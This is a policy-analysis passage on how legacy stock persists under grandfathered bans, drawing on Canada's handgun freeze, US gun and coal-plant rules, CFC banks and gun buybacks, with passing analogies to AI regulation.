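The totals also combine firearms held by private owners with those held by businesses. A shop that exports its unsold handguns lowers the count without any private owner giving up a gun, so part of the decline in 2024 and 2025 may have come from dealers clearing stock they could no longer sell. Private holdings may have fallen more slowly than the total. Owners outside Canada affect the totals much less, since they had only about 2,100 of the restricted firearms in 2025.

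A change in the law can move guns out of the restricted class overnight. The number of restricted firearms fell by about 67,000 in 2020, the year the government first banned some 1,500 models of assault-style firearm. The RCMP does not give a cause, but the ban is the most likely one. The number of prohibited firearms also fell slightly that year, so the missing guns were not simply added to the prohibited count. The government banned more models in December 2024 and March 2025, which may explain some of the recent decline too.

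A gun can come off the register while its owner still has it, because revoking a registration certificate makes the gun unlawful to keep but somebody still has to collect it. Officials revoked 9,529 certificates in 2025, for restricted and prohibited firearms combined. The register also excludes smuggled and homemade handguns.

Because of these gaps, the 40-year half-life is an estimate for a class of registered firearms, and the half-life of privately owned handguns could be longer if dealers and reclassification account for much of the decline. The shift from growth to decline is more certain. The number of registered handguns grew by about 47,000 a year between 2010 and 2020. If the number of restricted firearms had kept growing at that pace after 2022, Canada would have had about 1.26 million of them by the end of 2025, roughly 170,000 more than it did. So far the freeze has had much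 more effect by keeping new guns out than by reducing the number already owned.

### The effect on crime

Police-recorded handgun crime has fallen since the freeze. *Firearms and violent crime in Canada, 2024* (Perreault, 2026) reports 19.7 violent crimes involving a handgun per 100,000 people in 2022, 18.3 in 2023 and 17.6 in 2024. The rate fell by 11 per cent over those two years, while violent crime as a whole rose by about 4 per cent.

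The freeze is unlikely to explain much of the fall in violent handgun crime between 2022 and 2024. Violent crime involving rifles and shotguns also fell by 11 per cent over those two years, although the handgun freeze did not cover those guns and the main ban on assault-style rifles dates from 2020. The handgun rate was also unusually high to begin with. In 2022 it was the highest since comparable records began in 2009, and by 2024 it had only returned to about its 2021 level.

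Trends also differed between cities. From 2023 to 2024, the rate of violent crime involving firearms of all kinds fell by 31 per cent in Vancouver and 10 per cent in Montréal but rose by 12 per cent in Toronto, to its highest level in 15 years. All three cities were under the same freeze, so local causes such as gang conflicts and smuggling routes probably mattered more than the freeze did.

There is also little reason to expect a visible effect yet. The RCMP traced 2,814 crime guns to a known source in 2024. Of these, 17 per cent were smuggled handguns and 9 per cent were handguns from within Canada, according to Global News' *Most traced crime guns sourced within Canada, RCMP reports say*, so about a third of the traced handguns were domestic. If crime with domestic handguns fell in proportion to the registered stock, the 3.4 per cent decline since 2023 would have cut handgun crime by little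 more than 1 per cent. The yearly rate varies by far more than that. It rose by 13 per cent in 2022 and fell by 7 per cent in 2023.

The tracing figures are incomplete. Ontario and Quebec have their own tracing agencies, so the RCMP's sample does not represent the country, and the RCMP could not find a source for about a third of the crime guns it traced that year. Its definition of a crime gun also includes some guns that nobody had used in a crime, such as those police found that no owner had reported lost or stolen. However, an older national figure supports the same conclusion about handguns. The Canada Gazette reports that 72 per cent of the crime handguns successfully traced in 2020 had come from abroad, though the split was closer to even in some provinces.

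### Critics and supporters

In *Off Target*, an evaluation published by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2026), an Ottawa think tank, Noah Schwartz and two colleagues argue for ending the freeze. They found no scholarly evidence in favour of a handgun ban, and they note that 33 of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, let civilians own handguns for recreation. They also point out that Canadian buyers already had to take safety training, hold a licence, have a reason for owning a handgun and register it. Most of the police officers they asked about the freeze reported "zero impact".

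Other officers described side effects. One said that within six to twelve months, straw purchasing (a licensed buyer secretly buying for someone else) had almost stopped and seizures of smuggled guns had risen sharply. Officers also reported a large rise in black-market prices. Another said the freeze had "turbocharged" the making of homemade guns, many of which are now 3D-printed.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with "zero impact". If straw purchasing collapsed and illegal guns became more expensive, the freeze did cut off one source of supply and raise the price of the alternatives. The total number of guns reaching criminals may have fallen, stayed the same or risen, depending on how easily smugglers replaced the lost supply, and the interviews are too few to show which happened. Homemade guns were still a small share of the crime guns in the RCMP's own tracing work in 2024, at 67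 of 4,197.

Smuggling is the critics' best argument. *Off Target* reports that a handgun bought in the United States can sell in Canada at a markup of more than 1,000 per cent. That profit gives smugglers a strong reason to replace whatever the legal market stops supplying. Perreault reports that 80 per cent of people accused of shooting homicides in 2024 had no valid licence for the type of gun involved. But that figure does not show where their guns came from, because a thief or a straw buyer can pass a lawfully bought handgun to someone without a licence.

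The government's case for the freeze rests on the number of legally owned handguns. Public Safety Canada told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that research links the availability of firearms in developed countries to firearm crime, and that the freeze would stop the number of lawful handguns from growing. The Canada Gazette also mentions domestic violence, suicide and mass shootings. The objection that handguns can be smuggled is weaker for these harms, because the danger may come from a lawful owner or someone in the same household who would never approach a trafficker.

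The freeze mainly protects against those harms in households that would otherwise have acquired a first handgun. A household that already had one in 2022 faces the same risk as before, unless the owner gives it up or loses their licence. A possession ban like the one on assault-style rifles would also cover those households, but the government would have to collect about a million handguns and probably pay for them.

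CKPGToday reported that Canada's homicide rate fell by 16 per cent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2014. The figure covers killings by every method, so it cannot show whether fewer handgun killings contributed to the fall. A good test of the freeze would compare where crime handguns came from before and after it in every province, including the two that trace their own crime guns. If the freeze works as its supporters expect, recently sold domestic guns should become rarer among crime handguns well before the total stock shrinks much.

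### The US ban on assault weapons and large magazines

From September 1994 to September 2004, US federal law banned the manufacture and sale of new semi-automatic assault weapons and new ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Weapons and magazines made before the cut-off were exempt, so owners could keep them, sell them or leave them to their heirs.

Whether a magazine was legal under the American ban depended on when it was made, regardless of who owned it at the time. This gave manufacturers a different incentive from the one in Canada. A Canadian dealer with unsold handguns on the cut-off date lost most of the market for them, so dealers rushed to sell before then. An American manufacturer could go on selling exempt magazines for years, and so had a reason to make as many as possible before the ban and hold them until prices rose.

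Resale also slowed the decline under the American ban. Owners could sell the items they already had or leave them to heirs, so the stock shrank only as items broke, disappeared or ended up with the police. In Canada, by contrast, a handgun usually has to leave private hands when its owner dies. Even at Canada's recent rate of loss, the American stock would have fallen by only about 16 per cent in ten years.

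The stock of exempt magazines was especially hard to deplete. Magazines are small, cheap and durable, owners did not have to register them, and an old one looks much like a new one. Importers could also bring in old magazines from abroad, which added to the American stock while the ban was in force. The ban expired before that stock was depleted.

Most evidence on the effects of American assault weapon bans is discouraging. *Off Target* reviews thirteen peer-reviewed studies of these bans, published between 2000 and 2024. Only two supported the bans, and neither separated the effect of banning the weapons from that of banning large magazines. Other studies found that state and federal bans had no effect on firearm homicides or on the number of mass shootings. However, research has linked limits on magazines to a lower risk of fatal mass shootings.

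The review attributes the weak results to criminals' preference for handguns, which are easier to hide than rifles. The exempt stock may also have contributed. A study of the federal ban measures what happened when new sales stopped and old weapons stayed on the market, so a finding of no effect is weak evidence of what would have happened if the government had also removed the old weapons. Both explanations may be right. If criminals seldom use a type of gun, removing the exempt ones would achieve little, but if they use it often, the exemption could undo much of the ban.

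### The closed register of machine guns

In May 1986 the United States stopped adding new machine guns to the federal registry for civilian owners. People can still own and trade guns registered before then, but each transfer needs federal approval. Prices have risen because people still want to buy these guns and no new ones can enter the market.

At the higher price an owner has almost no reason to scrap a machine gun, and an heir who doesn't want it can sell it. The stock can therefore last for generations, so the freeze fails if its aim is to reduce the number of guns.

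A freeze can still succeed if its aim is to keep machine guns away from criminals. Few are lawfully owned, each is registered to a named owner, and officials check every buyer. A criminal can usually find a cheaper weapon that nobody can trace, and an owner who sold a machine gun illegally would risk prison and lose a valuable asset. The magazines exempted from the 1994 ban had none of these protections.

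Canada's handguns fall between the two. They are registered, but there are about a million of them, and most owners cannot sell to another private buyer. This restriction should lower the lawful resale price while scarcity raises the black-market price. As the gap widens, an owner could gain more by selling a handgun illegally and reporting it stolen, so the freeze depends more on officials checking what registered owners still have.

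## Old power plants and refrigerants: why exempt products stay in use

A power plant needs more upkeep every year and a refrigerator eventually leaks or breaks, while a well-kept handgun barely wears out. Even so, a freeze on new plants or refrigerators often takes more than a few decades to clear out the old ones, because restricting new units makes the old ones worth more, as happened with American machine guns. Many US coal plants that Congress exempted in the 1970s ran for decades longer than it expected.

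### Repairing or replacing

The decision starts with a single owner. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, sets out the rule for a car that has broken down. The owner scraps it if

value in working order − value as scrap < cost of repair

Suppose the car would sell for $2,000 in working order and $300 as scrap, and the repair costs $1,800. Repairing it adds only $1,700 in value, so the owner scraps it. Then suppose a new emission standard makes new cars more expensive. Some buyers turn to used cars, which raises the price of this one to $2,200. The same repair now adds $1,900, so the owner pays for it and the car stays on the road.

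The same logic applies to machines in a factory. A firm keeps a machine until its yearly maintenance cost equals its yearly earnings. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 and earns $100,000 a year, and its maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by $10,000 each year. The firm retires it after ten years. Ignoring interest, its earnings minus maintenance over those years equal its purchase price. If a rule for new machines raises their price to $720,000, firms will stop buying them until product prices rise enough for a machine to earn $120,000 a year. Firms will then keep every machine, including the exempt ones, for twelve years instead of ten.

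Keeping old units longer can raise total pollution for a time. Suppose there are 100 old units, each emitting 10 tonnes a year, and owners replace ten of them a year with new units that emit 4 tonnes. Emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to 940 in the first year. A stricter rule would cut a new unit's emissions to 2 tonnes, but if the extra cost led owners to replace only five a year, emissions would fall only to 960 in the first year. They would stay higher than without the stricter rule until year 15, and would eventually settle at 200 tonnes instead of 400. If owners still replaced eight a year, emissions would be lower with the stricter rule from the start.

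In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht applied this reasoning to the US emission standards for 1981 cars. By Stavins's account, he estimated how new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and how much the standards added to the cost of a car. He projected that the standards would reduce new-car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years. Compared with emissions without the standards, carbon monoxide would be about 1 per cent higher over the first four years and hydrocarbons up to 2 per cent higher, while nitrogen oxides would fall throughout. After six years emissions of all three would be lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 per cent lower and hydrocarbons 15 per cent lower.

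In 2001 he found a less favourable case in California's plan to make carmakers include zero-emission vehicles in their 1998 sales. Carmakers would have spread the cost across their other models, which would have cut new-car purchases by 2 to 3 per cent. The older cars that people kept would have added more pollution than the zero-emission cars prevented.

Stavins expects the problem to be worst for goods that last a long time, pollute more as they age and are much dirtier than their replacements. Cars wear out soon enough that any rise in emissions is brief, but power plants last longer. The comparison with AI depends on whether new models are safer than old ones. If new models have better safeguards, a freeze would keep customers on less protected ones. If they differ mainly in being able to do more damage, a freeze would still prolong the use of old models, but that would not increase the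 total danger.

### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to set emission limits for new plants, and left existing plants mainly to the states. Large coal boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. The gas causes acid rain and harms the lungs. Amendments in 1977 in effect required new boilers to have scrubbers, which remove it from the exhaust.

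Exempt boilers had a large cost advantage because they avoided the expense of scrubbers. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates of $25 million to $150 million to install a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it. A new boiler also needed a permit, which took an average of 16 months to obtain between 2002 and 2014.

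Congress expected the exemption to end as plants retired after about 30 years of operation. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted at a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But Bialek and colleagues estimate that more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

The exemption also affected which plants utilities ran. Scrubbers are expensive to operate, so when demand was low, utilities reduced output from their new, cleaner plants and ran the old ones at full capacity, according to a 1993 analysis by Stanton that Stavins cites.

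### The fight over "modification"

Under the law, an old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a physical or operational change that significantly increased emissions. The plant then had to go through New Source Review, the permit process for new plants. But the EPA's 1980 rules exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" without defining the phrase, as the National Academies' *Regulatory Overview* explains. An owner could rebuild an old plant in stages and call each stage routine. The EU AI Act's "significant change" test leaves a similar loophole.

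The Wisconsin Electric Power Company tested the limits of the exemption at its Port Washington plant, whose five coal units dated from 1935 to 1960. The units had deteriorated, and one was out of service because it might fail catastrophically. The company planned to replace major parts, including steam drums, so that units due to retire in 1992 could run until 2010. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that this work was not routine, partly because owners would normally do it only once or twice in a unit's life.

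However, the court rejected the EPA's method of deciding whether the work would increase emissions. The agency had compared what the plant actually emitted before the change with the most it could emit afterwards. That method could discourage cleaner equipment. A cement company in Puerto Rico ran its kilns at 60 per cent of capacity and emitted 1,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A new kiln would have emitted 578 tons at the same rate of use but could have emitted 1,250 tons at full capacity, so the company needed a permit.

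After the Wisconsin decision, the EPA let power companies compare a plant's past emissions with their own projections, and required some of them to document emissions for five years after changing a plant. Allowing projections made it easier to install cleaner equipment, but it also let a company that wanted to keep its exemption make the forecast that the exemption depended on.

Heutel (2010) notes in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* that the government did little to enforce the rule on modifications until the late 1990s. In November 1999 the EPA began suing power companies for rebuilding plants without permits. The companies replied that the industry had always done such work and needed it to keep the electricity supply reliable. By August 2005 nine companies had settled. They agreed to spend about $5.3 billion on measures that would eventually remove more than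 650,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and paid $35 million in penalties.

President George W. Bush's administration tried to widen the exemption. In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that would have treated more equipment replacements as routine, but a court suspended it before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. The administration argued that looser rules would help the environment by letting owners modernise. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) accept that the policy encouraged some useful modernisation but argue that it discouraged other improvements. They also point out that owners have even more reason to keep an old plant if they can modernise it without meeting the standards for new ones.

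A strict rule on modifications can also discourage owners from improving exempt plants that stay in use. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that the risk of enforcement led owners to invest less in old plants. But a loose rule can let owners renew exempt plants indefinitely. The time limit that Shavell suggests would avoid this choice, because a plant would eventually have to comply whether or not its owner had changed it.

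The dispute continues in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Project Emissions Accounting* (2026), which criticises an accounting change from President Donald Trump's first term. The group says the change weakened the duty of power plants and refineries to modernise their pollution controls.

### Effects on plant lifetimes and emissions

The best recent estimate comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which uses a new dataset of state sulphur rules to separate their effects from those of the federal exemption. It finds that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a fall from 4 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, half the exempt boilers would still be running after 43 years, compared with 17 years without the exemption.

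Bialek-Gregory and colleagues also found that exempt boilers ran for about 1,150 more hours a year because of the exemption. They put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The exemption was still causing this damage long after Congress created it, despite many later environmental rules.

The standards also made new plants cleaner, so longer lifetimes alone do not show that they raised total pollution. Heutel modelled how owners decide whether to scrap a boiler, add a scrubber or switch fuels, using data on about 1,800 US boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87 per cent of the boilers were exempt. In his simulation, ending the exemption that year led owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year and cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 60 per cent by 1995. When he assumed that owners could not replace coal boilers with oil or gas ones, emissions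 still fell by about 55 per cent, because many more owners installed scrubbers.

Heutel also simulated a rule about 10 per cent stricter for new boilers, with the exemption still in place. In the simulation, owners replaced fewer old boilers, as Gruenspecht's reasoning predicts, but emissions in 1995 were 10 per cent lower than without the change. The stricter rule mainly discouraged owners from building new coal boilers, which still emitted much more sulphur dioxide than oil or gas ones.

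Earlier studies of power plants had mixed results. Stavins reports that Maloney and Brady concluded in 1988 that regulation had delayed retirements and harmed the environment. In 1993 Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but that a plant's age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. One possible reason is that new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so an old plant was not always much dirtier than a new one.

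The evidence that strict rules for new units keep old power plants running is therefore much stronger than the evidence that such rules increase total emissions. The greater loss came from leaving the old plants uncontrolled. Heutel's estimate of 60 per cent is only a rough guide to the size of that loss, because owners with high clean-up costs may have lobbied for exemptions, which would bias it. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts whether regulating the old plants would have worked.

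### What finally closed the plants

Congress reduced the advantage of old plants in 1990, when it created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. From 1995 the largest boilers needed a permit for every ton they emitted, whatever their age, and smaller boilers came under the same rule later. The government gave existing plants many permits free. Owners kept receiving them after closing a plant, so, as Bialek and colleagues point out, they had no reason to keep one open just to collect permits. By contrast, an owner who closed a plant lost the plant's exemption from the standards for new plants.

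The 1990 law also set deadlines that led, after two decades and several lawsuits, to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, according to Power Magazine. These standards covered existing plants. The magazine reported that most of the remaining coal plants built before 1970 would probably retire within several years. Harvey (2016), in the trade newsletter *GHG Daily*, names cheap natural gas as another possible cause of the closures.

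It is hard to say how much cheap gas and the required pollution controls each contributed to the closures, because the two pressures strengthen each other. Cheap gas lowers the price of electricity, which makes owners less willing to pay for new controls. Some plants might have stayed open if they had faced only one of these pressures. The plants closed when they became unprofitable to run, and the ban on building new ones without controls had, if anything, delayed this.

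A government can also restore the advantage of old plants. About 70 coal plants have received new exemptions from some Clean Air Act requirements, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Rolling Back Clean Air Protections* (2026). The group also reports that the power sector's emissions rose by nearly 4 per cent in 2025, partly because coal generation increased, but it does not say how much of the rise in emissions came from the newly exempt plants.

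### CFCs left in refrigerators and foams

Unlike a coal plant, which stops polluting when it closes, an old refrigerator may do the most damage when someone scraps it. Many contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and warm the climate once they escape. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989, phased out production of CFCs, first in developed countries and then in developing ones. Countries agreed to end nearly all production of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010. The treaty did not prohibit the continuing leaks from existing refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam.

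Scientists call the gas still held in products a bank. In the 1970s most CFCs escaped soon after production, because manufacturers used them mainly in spray cans, spray foam and solvents. As countries ended those uses, more of the gas went into products designed to hold it. In the 1990s up to 90 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced went into banks, according to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020).

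The simplest way to estimate a bank is to subtract all past emissions from all past production. But the result is very sensitive to small errors. If factories produced 100 tonnes and 90 escaped, 10 remain. If they produced 105, 15 remain, so a 5 per cent error in production changes the bank by 50 per cent. Lickley and colleagues found almost exactly this effect for CFC-11 in 2011.

The result also depends on how long the gas survives in the atmosphere. Scientists estimate past emissions from the amount of gas now in the air, and the faster the gas breaks down, the more of it must have escaped to leave that amount. In the simple calculation, a lifetime of 45 years implied that the CFC-11 bank was empty by 2010, while lifetimes averaging about 63 years implied that nearly a million tonnes remained.

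Lickley and colleagues therefore combined measurements of the air with records of production, counts of equipment and estimates of how fast each product leaks. They used Bayesian statistics, which narrow a range of plausible values to those that fit the observations. They concluded that factories had probably produced 13 per cent more CFC-11 since 1955 than earlier assessments assumed, and that the banks of both gases were larger than recent assessments suggested. They found that some of the CFC-12 bank remained, although an international assessment in 2018 had treated it as empty.

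By one estimate, if nobody collects the gas, leaks from the banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the climate effect at up to 10 billion tonnes, more than the roughly 7 billion tonnes by which the European Union had pledged to cut its emissions between 2019 and 2030.

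### How scientists detected new CFC-11

Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2010, and its concentration in the air was falling. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed and that emissions must have risen. Their method relies on a simple balance:

yearly emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down that year

The gas has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 1.9 per cent of it breaks down each year. If nobody released any more, the total would fall at that rate. The more slowly it falls, the more gas is still escaping.

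Higher emissions did not by themselves prove that anyone had broken the treaty, since old foam and equipment can lawfully leak, so the size of this bank of stored chemicals mattered. Lickley and colleagues found that leaks could explain most of the CFC-11 emissions up to 2012 but not the increase after that. A later paper, *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), estimated that 23,200 tonnes a year came from unexpected sources between 2014 and 2016. Meanwhile, emissions from the banks were shrinking faster than total emissions.

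They also estimated unexpected emissions of 18,300 tonnes a year for CFC-12 and 7,800 for CFC-113, another ozone-depleting gas. Both estimates depend heavily on their finding that the gases break down faster than scientists had thought. The CFC-113 figure is also harder to interpret, because the treaty still allows factories to produce it for making other chemicals, and some of it may leak.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the CFC-11 increase to eastern China. Follow-up studies published in 2021 found that by 2019 emissions in eastern China and worldwide had fallen back to about their level before the increase. Much of the illegal gas probably went into new insulating foam, which can leak it for decades.

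Scientists could detect the violation without relying on countries' reports or access to factories. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and lasts for about half a century, so a few remote stations can measure the world total. Stations downwind of an industrial region can then help locate the source. The treaty had also ended nearly all legal production, so any large emissions that the banks could not explain pointed to new production.

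The gas left in exempt equipment and foam, known as the bank, made illegal production harder to detect. If scientists overestimate how fast the bank leaks, they can mistake emissions from illegal production for leaks of old gas. *Unfinished business* warns that poor estimates of the banks still limit attempts to measure illicit production. If governments had counted the old equipment and foam when production ended, later cheating would have been easier to identify. Banned AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air, so inspectors would have to look for it through the chips and electricity it uses.

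## Buybacks and paid replacement

A government that doesn't want to wait for exempt items to wear out can pay holders to give them up. New Zealand used a buyback to account for about 95 per cent of one well-recorded class of banned firearms within a year. Elsewhere the share has been lower or is unknown, often because nobody knew how many items there were at the start.

### The terms of a buyback

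Governments usually pay only lawful holders. Australia's current scheme covers only lawfully held firearms, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. Canada let businesses claim only if they had held a firearms licence since before the relevant ban, according to its government's *Eligibility for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses*. Such limits stop newcomers from acquiring items to sell to the state. They also exclude illegal holders, who may be the most dangerous, although an amnesty without payment can cover them.

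A buyback can set prices from a fixed list or by valuing each item. In the first phase of its scheme, New South Wales pays A$1,000 for any centrefire rifle and A$450 for any air rifle, according to *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* by Albanese, Minns and colleagues. A fixed list is quick to apply, but owners get as much for a worn rifle as for a good one, so an owner who must give up one rifle out of five will probably hand in the worst.

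If holders may lawfully keep an item, only those who value it at less than the price offered will sell. Under a possession ban, a lower price may be enough, because an owner who refuses it can no longer lawfully use or sell the item. Canada runs a voluntary payment scheme for the assault-style firearms it has banned, but owners must obey the ban whether or not they join (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026). Those who missed the deadline of 31 March 2026 will not be paid.

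The government also needs proof that the item is gone. New Zealand's police tagged each gun and tracked it until its destruction, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). This kind of tracking can't prove that a holder has deleted every copy of a file.

Finally, the rules determine what holders may buy with the money. If the owner of a banned semi-automatic rifle buys a permitted bolt-action one, the number of guns stays the same but fewer can fire rapidly. The US programme for network equipment is partly meant to pay for replacements, because telephone companies have to keep their networks running.

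### Knowing the starting number

The number of items surrendered is not enough on its own to judge whether a buyback has succeeded, because the number remaining also matters. If holders surrender 60,000 items, 20,000 remain if there were 80,000 to begin with, but 180,000 remain if there were 240,000.

Governments also publish different kinds of count. Declaring an item tells the government about it, but the holder may still withdraw or fail to turn up. The stock shrinks only when officials collect the item or someone disables it.

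| Programme | Given up | Estimated share of the stock | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 640,000 firearms | 43% of a rough estimate of 1.5 million | A$304 million paid to owners | Researchers disagree about deaths |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 firearms, including some modified to comply | Between 26% and nearly all | About NZ$120 million in compensation | Not known when auditors reported in 2020 |
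| Canada, 2024–26 | Over 12,000 collected from businesses by April 2025; no later total | Unknown; individuals declared about 41% of their estimated holdings | Budget of C$742.5 million | Too early to tell |
| Russian weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes | Roughly 40% of Russia's stock | About $17 billion | Material for some 20,000 warheads became reactor fuel |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks | All the listed equipment in 53 of 126 projects by June 2026 | 42% of projects | $4.98 billion in approved costs | Security benefit not measured |

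### How expected payment changes behaviour

The risk of a future ban deters buyers less if they expect compensation. Suppose a rifle costs $1,000 and a year's use of it is worth $200 to a buyer, who could then resell it at full price. There is an even chance that the government will ban it by the end of the year. Without compensation, the expected loss from a ban is $500, which is more than the $200 benefit, so the buyer decides against it. With full compensation, the expected loss is zero, so the buyer purchases the rifle. If the government pays half the price, the expected loss is $250, which is still enough to deter this buyer. Kaplow's flood example follows the same logic.

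If the payment exceeds an item's cost, people can also profit by acquiring items just to surrender them. The danger is greatest for things that are cheap to make, such as copies of a model's weights. A government that paid for each surrendered copy would encourage people to make more.

An early eligibility date limits both effects, because anyone who acquires the item later gets nothing. An early date for setting prices stops a rush of buyers from raising the payments. Australia based its 1996 gun buyback payments on prices in March of that year, the month before the massacre that led to the ban. Canada used 2020 prices for the gun models it banned that year, according to a government answer published on openparliament.ca.

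A buyback also works better when the government acts quickly, because buyers have little time to stock up. This was true in both Australia, where ministers agreed on their ban 12 days after the massacre, and New Zealand, which restricted sales six days after the attack that prompted its ban, on the day it announced its plans. Lawmakers have been debating limits on AI for much longer, so a promise to buy back chips could influence purchases well before any cut-off date.

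After repeated buybacks, owners may come to expect another. Western Australia held six voluntary buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026. The Government of Western Australia's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* reports that owners and dealers gave up 83,764 guns and that gun ownership fell by 24 per cent in two years. The state also tightened its gun laws over the same period, so payment was not the only reason to sell. An owner who expected a seventh buyback could have held out for a better price.

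### Australia after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. On 10 May, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. They also agreed on a 12-month amnesty with compensation. The federal government paid for the compensation through a one-year increase in the income tax levy for public health insurance.

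The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that owners had surrendered about 640,000 banned firearms by the end of September 1997 and received about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun. The federal government also paid the states and territories about A$57 million to run the scheme. Most owners seem to have thought the prices fair. In a survey by a shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they were paid.

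The auditors could not judge how much of the stock the scheme had removed, because the government had never set a target. Some states had no firearms register. Officials added up uncertain state estimates to reach a national figure of about 1.5 million relevant weapons. If that figure is right, owners gave up about 43 per cent.

A telephone survey in mid-1997 suggested a much higher share, with about 73 per cent of people who had owned a banned gun saying they no longer had one. Owners had surrendered about 450,000 guns by then. If the people who kept their guns had as many each as those who gave them up, the original stock would have been only about 620,000, fewer than owners eventually surrendered. Some respondents may not have admitted to keeping guns, and others may not have known which models were illegal.

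The scheme also brought in weapons that officials had not planned for, including machine guns, grenade launchers and flamethrowers that were already illegal. Without legal authority, a federal office told the states that it would reimburse payments for these too. The Northern Territory paid about A$440,000 for 23 aircraft cannon from the Second World War, roughly A$20,000 each, while Queensland had paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. One Tasmanian dealer received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine gun parts.

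Buying illegal machine guns may have been good for public safety, but the government had not decided to do it or budgeted for it. Parliament had to pass a second law to cover the payments. South Australia and Western Australia accepted these guns without paying for them, and the auditors thought the federal government should have considered doing the same.

Some owners replaced their guns. Imports of rifles and shotguns rose significantly in the year to June 1997, and the Australian Institute of Criminology cites anecdotal evidence that owners were spending their compensation on legal models. The buyback therefore reduced the number of rapid-fire guns by more than it reduced the total number of guns.

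### The dispute over deaths

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the 1996 gun laws and kept falling afterward. In *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007), Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran compared deaths after 1996 with a projection of the earlier trends and found no clear effect on gun homicides. Gun suicides fell faster than projected, but suicides by other methods later fell too, so the cause may have been something other than the laws.

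In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) compared Australian states. They reasoned that if the buyback reduced deaths, deaths should have fallen most where owners gave up the most guns per person. Comparing states is the stronger design because the new licensing and storage rules applied in every state while the number of guns surrendered varied, though Australia has only eight states and territories to compare. They estimated that the buyback had cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less precise, because Australia has few gun homicides.

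Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones (2016) found that in the 18 years before the new laws there were 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed, and in the following two decades there were none. Gun deaths also fell faster after 1996 than before, but deaths by other methods fell even more. They therefore could not say whether the laws caused the change in gun deaths. The evidence is best for suicide and mass shootings, and weak for ordinary homicide.

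By December 2025 Australians owned more guns than they had at the time of Port Arthur, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a statement reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *One Of American Gun Owners’ Worst Nightmares Is Actually Happening In Australia*. The 1996 laws set no general limit on buying permitted guns, and ordinary purchases eventually outnumbered the guns that the buyback had removed. Self-loading rifles remained banned for most owners, however, and because the population had grown by about half, there may still have been fewer guns per person.

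### The buyback after Bondi

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The next month the federal government passed a law for a new national buyback. The buyback covers newly reclassified guns and any above new limits on how many a person may own. In New South Wales those limits are four guns for recreational hunters and ten for farmers and sport shooters.

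New South Wales has a better count of the guns owned before its buyback than Australia had in 1996, because the state registers firearms. Albanese and Minns announced that the state expects the changes to affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 per cent of those on its register, and about 50,000 licence holders. Buying all 274,000 guns at the fixed prices would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million. A second phase, due in early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 each for more valuable guns.

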